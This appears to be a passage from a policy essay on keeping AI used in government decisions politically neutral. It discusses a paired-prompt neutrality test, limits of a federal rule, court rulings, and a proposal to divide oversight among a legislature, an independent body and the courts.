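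Developers have mostly used language models to judge whether AI responses are politically neutral. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same help from opposite political positions, such as an essay arguing for the Democratic approach to healthcare and another arguing for the Republican one. A Claude model graded whether the two responses showed equal depth, engagement and quality of argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent and Opus 4.1 scored 95, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, while Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, also graded by a language model. Anthropic has since repeated its test on later Claude models.

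Anthropic's grader did not put Anthropic's own models first, which is reassuring. Still, the test measures equal treatment, not accuracy. If the evidence strongly favours one side, two equally persuasive essays will score well and leave one reader misinformed. Those essays would fall short of the federal rule's truth-seeking principle but might satisfy its neutrality principle.

### From answers to decisions

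A model could pass all of these tests and still run a biased housing system. It might describe marriage and single life with perfect balance when asked, yet rank married couples higher whenever it assesses housing applications.

An auditor's paired test files are the nearest equivalent of Anthropic's paired prompts. But political prompts come in natural opposites that deserve equal treatment, and applicants' files don't. A file that mentions severe asthma, for example, ought to get a different result from one that doesn't. The authority would have to list the traits that must not affect the result, and that list would largely define neutrality.

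The federal rule lets a developer encode an ideological judgement that is "readily accessible to the end user", but in a housing office the end user is the official operating the system. The supplier could tell the managers that the system favours married couples, and an unmarried mother whose application they refused might never hear of it. A rule for binding decisions would also have to require disclosure to the people subject to them.

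More seriously, the rule restrains suppliers much more than the government. If managers instructed a neutral model to favour married couples because marriage is the best way to live, the supplier would not have broken the rule, because the user asked for the judgement. A liberal state has most reason to fear this use of its power. A June 2026 presidential memorandum on national security goes further by barring military and intelligence agencies from using AI to "embed ideological bias", according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. A similar ban for civilian agencies would have to cover their instructions, weights and thresholds, and require a reason for each that does not rank ways of life.

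Many systems that decide cases are not language models. Agencies must apply M-26-04 to language models they buy but can choose whether to apply it to other kinds of system, so it may not cover a risk score like COMPAS. The rule's main penalty is the loss of a contract, which does not reopen anyone's case. Refused applicants would need a right to a new decision once an auditor or court found the system biased.

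### Who should write the definition

The executive can act quickly and learn from experience, as GSA did when it dropped wording that contractors could not satisfy. But it also runs the agencies, so it would define neutrality for its own decisions, and Madison warned against letting people judge their own cause. A new president can also replace the definition immediately, which gives suppliers a reason to please whoever holds office.

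A legislature has a better claim than officials to define neutrality, because voters elected it and the opposition can argue and vote in public. But a majority could write its own list of dogmas. Requiring a two-thirds vote would make that harder, though it might also leave the state with no definition. Legislators may also settle for vague words like "unbiased", which would hand the choice back to officials.

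Courts are good at narrowing such words when the law already gives them a settled meaning. In March 2026, Trump issued a separate order forbidding federal contractors to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities". Judge Adam Abelson found that phrase "far from self-explanatory", but in October he declined to block the order because its text defined the phrase as disparate treatment by race or ethnicity, an established legal term for intentional discrimination. National Law Review's *Court Refuses to Block Executive Order Barring 'Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities'* explains his reasoning. The challengers dropped their case two weeks later, having secured a narrow reading and several concessions from the government, according to National Law Review's *Plaintiffs Voluntarily Dismiss Challenge to EO 14398*.

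"Ideological dogma" has no comparable legal history, so a judge who had to apply it would largely be choosing its meaning. Courts also have to wait for someone to sue. They are better placed to stop abuses of a definition than to write one. Judge Lin stopped such an abuse when she found retaliation against Anthropic.

An independent body could employ people who know how to test systems, and fixed terms would protect them from a minister they annoyed. The Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister over the benefits affair, and a department would have been very unlikely to fine itself. Even so, the practice continued long after the authority received a tip about it. Independence would not make the body's members neutral, and whoever appointed them would influence the result.

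Developers know their models best and can test every version before release. M-26-04 leaves much of the measuring to them, since an agency that wants evidence of bias usually starts with the supplier's own tests. But developers have no public mandate and want to win contracts, so their scores are useful evidence but someone else should make the decision.

Responsibility for keeping an AI authority neutral seems best divided among a legislature, an independent body and the courts. The legislature should list the traits that may not affect a decision and forbid justifications that rank ways of life. The independent body should test the system against that law, using the developer's evidence and its own, and the courts should hear people whom the system refused. This arrangement still takes a side, because it favours equal treatment over the belief that the state should reward the faithful or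 the married. But a woman who wants her family near a mosque and a man who wants no ties could both live under it without the state declaring either life better.
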